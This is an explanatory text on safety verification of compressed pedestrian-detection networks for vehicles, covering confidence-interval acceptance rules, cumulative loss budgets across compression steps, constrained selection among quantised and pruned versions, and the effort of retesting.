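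The result for all pedestrians shows the opposite problem. The increase is statistically significant, but its interval runs only from about 0.06 to 0.54 points, which is within a limit of 1 point. A significance test is therefore the wrong test for approval. A better rule is to pass a version only if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. A small test set makes a version less likely to pass under this rule, whereas it makes a harmful version more likely to pass a significance test.

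The rule also helps when there are many KPIs. If a team runs 20 independent significance tests on a harmless compression step, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05. The team may then get used to dismissing such results as bad luck. If it uses intervals instead, it can test a KPI on more images when the result is unclear.

### Small losses over ten steps

If a team compares each compressed version only with the one before it, small losses can add up without failing any check. For example, if each step is allowed to raise the pedestrian miss rate by up to 0.3 percentage points, ten steps can raise it from 2% to 5% even though every step passes.

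Statistical tests at each step can miss a loss that builds up over several steps. On 2,000 pedestrians, an increase of 0.3 percentage points in the miss rate is six additional misses. If one step newly misses 20 pedestrians and regains 14, McNemar's statistic is about 1.1 and the p-value is 0.30, so the team sees no evidence of harm. If the same happens at all ten steps, the final network misses 100 pedestrians, compared with 40 for the reference model. If it misses 80 that the reference model detected and detects 20 that the reference model missed, the statistic is 36, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

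A team can avoid this by setting one allowance for the loss across the whole process. If the total allowance is 1 point and the first three of ten steps use 0.8, only 0.2 points remain for the other seven, unless fine-tuning restores some of the loss. Comparing each version with the previous one still helps identify which step caused the loss, but the team should not use that comparison to decide whether a version passes.

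The same drift can occur between product generations. If last year's compressed network becomes this year's reference model, the comparison no longer includes the performance that network lost in compression. The absolute limits prevent this, as long as the team does not relax them with each generation.

### Choosing a version under hardware limits

Several versions may pass some of the limits, and the team then has to choose one. It can write the choice as an optimization problem:

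minimize C(v)

subject to Kᵢ(v) ≤ Lᵢ for every KPI i, and T(v) ≤ T_max

C(v) is the quantity to minimize for version v, such as its energy use. Kᵢ(v) is the measured value of KPI i, and Lᵢ is its limit. T(v) is the latency on the target hardware, and T_max is the deadline. Limits on memory and power take the same form. The team rejects any version that breaks a limit and picks the remaining version with the lowest C(v).

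The four versions below and all their figures are invented. The miss rates are for pedestrians within 25 m. The score is the average of the four measurements after each is divided by its limit, except energy, which is divided by 1 J. A lower score is better.

| Version | Latency | Missed by day | Missed at night | Energy per frame | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 50 ms | 2.0% | 5.0% | None | None |
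| A: FP16 | 62 ms | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.6 J | 0.99 |
| B: INT8 | 44 ms | 1.2% | 3.8% | 0.9 J | 0.79 |
| C: INT8, 30% of filters pruned | 36 ms | 1.3% | 4.5% | 0.7 J | 0.74 |
| D: INT8, 60% of filters pruned | 26 ms | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.4 J | 0.71 |

Version D has the best average score but misses more pedestrians at night than the limit allows. Its savings in time and energy offset this failure in the average. Version A is too slow. B and C meet all the limits, and C uses less energy, so the optimization selects C.

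Changing the weights does not reliably solve the problem. If the night miss rate counts double, C scores better than D, but D would score better again if it used only 0.2 J per frame. For any fixed set of weights, a large enough saving can make up for a broken KPI limit. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, the team uses a safer order. It first removes every network that fails the performance or robustness requirement, and only then weighs missed signs against false detections.

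Lower latency has some safety value, which the team can calculate in metres. D is 36 ms faster than A, and a car at 40 mph travels about 0.6 m in that time. The team could shorten D's required pedestrian detection distance by 0.6 m and measure its miss rate again. That is easier to defend than giving latency a weight of one quarter.

Confidence in C's result also depends on the size of the test. If its night miss rate of 4.5% comes from 18 misses among 400 pedestrians, the true rate could be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence. The team would need about 6,000 night pedestrians to show that a network with this measured rate is below the 5% limit. B's rate is further below the limit and would need a smaller test, so B may be the better choice if night images are scarce.

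If no version meets every limit, the team can try a different network or compression method, buy a faster chip or add another sensor. It can also restrict the ODD, for example by lowering the maximum speed or switching the function off in dense fog. Hawkins mentions the option of requiring operation only up to a certain level of fog. If the team instead raises the limit on missed pedestrians until a version passes, it must justify the change with a new risk analysis.

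### The cost of retesting

The main objection to this procedure is the time it takes. Testing ten compression steps before and after fine-tuning on three types of chip would require 60 full test campaigns. If each included thousands of simulated drives and new road recordings, development would take far too long.

Interviews with industry professionals suggest that testing many combinations of hardware and software is a burden, and that the work of verification can lead to shortcuts. Both are themes in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis based on twelve first-round interviews and six follow-ups. Some interviewees knew PAS 8800, but their organizations largely lacked formal procedures for following it.

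Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld nevertheless argue against leaving compliance until the end. Late corrections cost more, and a failed network may need new data, retraining and another verification round. Interviews cannot show how much money earlier testing would save, but the argument is plausible for compression because each step builds on the last.

A sensible compromise is to run quick checks at every compression step and full tests before release. For the quick checks, a team can use a fixed set of labelled images with many pedestrians at night, in fog and within braking distance. It needs to run the reference model on these images only once. A compressed network that takes 30 ms per image can process 10,000 images in five minutes. If the team runs the checks on the target hardware, it can also measure latency and memory use.

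Checks on recorded images can justify rejecting a version but not releasing it, because a version can do well on them and still drive badly, as in the Duckietown study. A team should add a short closed-loop test after the riskiest steps, such as a change of number format or a large cut in the number of filters. If the result for a small group is unclear, like the one for night pedestrians above, the team should test that condition more before continuing.

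Suppose a full test takes 100 units of effort and a quick check takes 1. Running a full test after each of ten compression steps takes 1,000 units, while running a quick check after each step and one full test at the end takes 110. If the final version fails, the team can find the step that caused the failure by testing a saved version from the middle, then continuing in the earlier or later half depending on the result. This search takes at most four full tests. A full test of the repaired network brings the total to at most 610 units, plus the effort of repeating the later steps.

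This saving depends on quick checks that catch most bad steps. If they miss several, the team may have to repeat the search and the repairs, and running full tests at each step could take less work. The search also works best when every version after the first failure also fails. But later fine-tuning or distillation can repair an earlier fault, so the search may find one harmful step and overlook another.

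The full test before release has to cover every chip and software version the network will run on, because the same INT8 network can give different outputs on different chips. It should include the final test set and closed-loop driving, and measure the worst-case latency of the whole system. A later update that changes the network needs the same full test, even if it only makes the file smaller.
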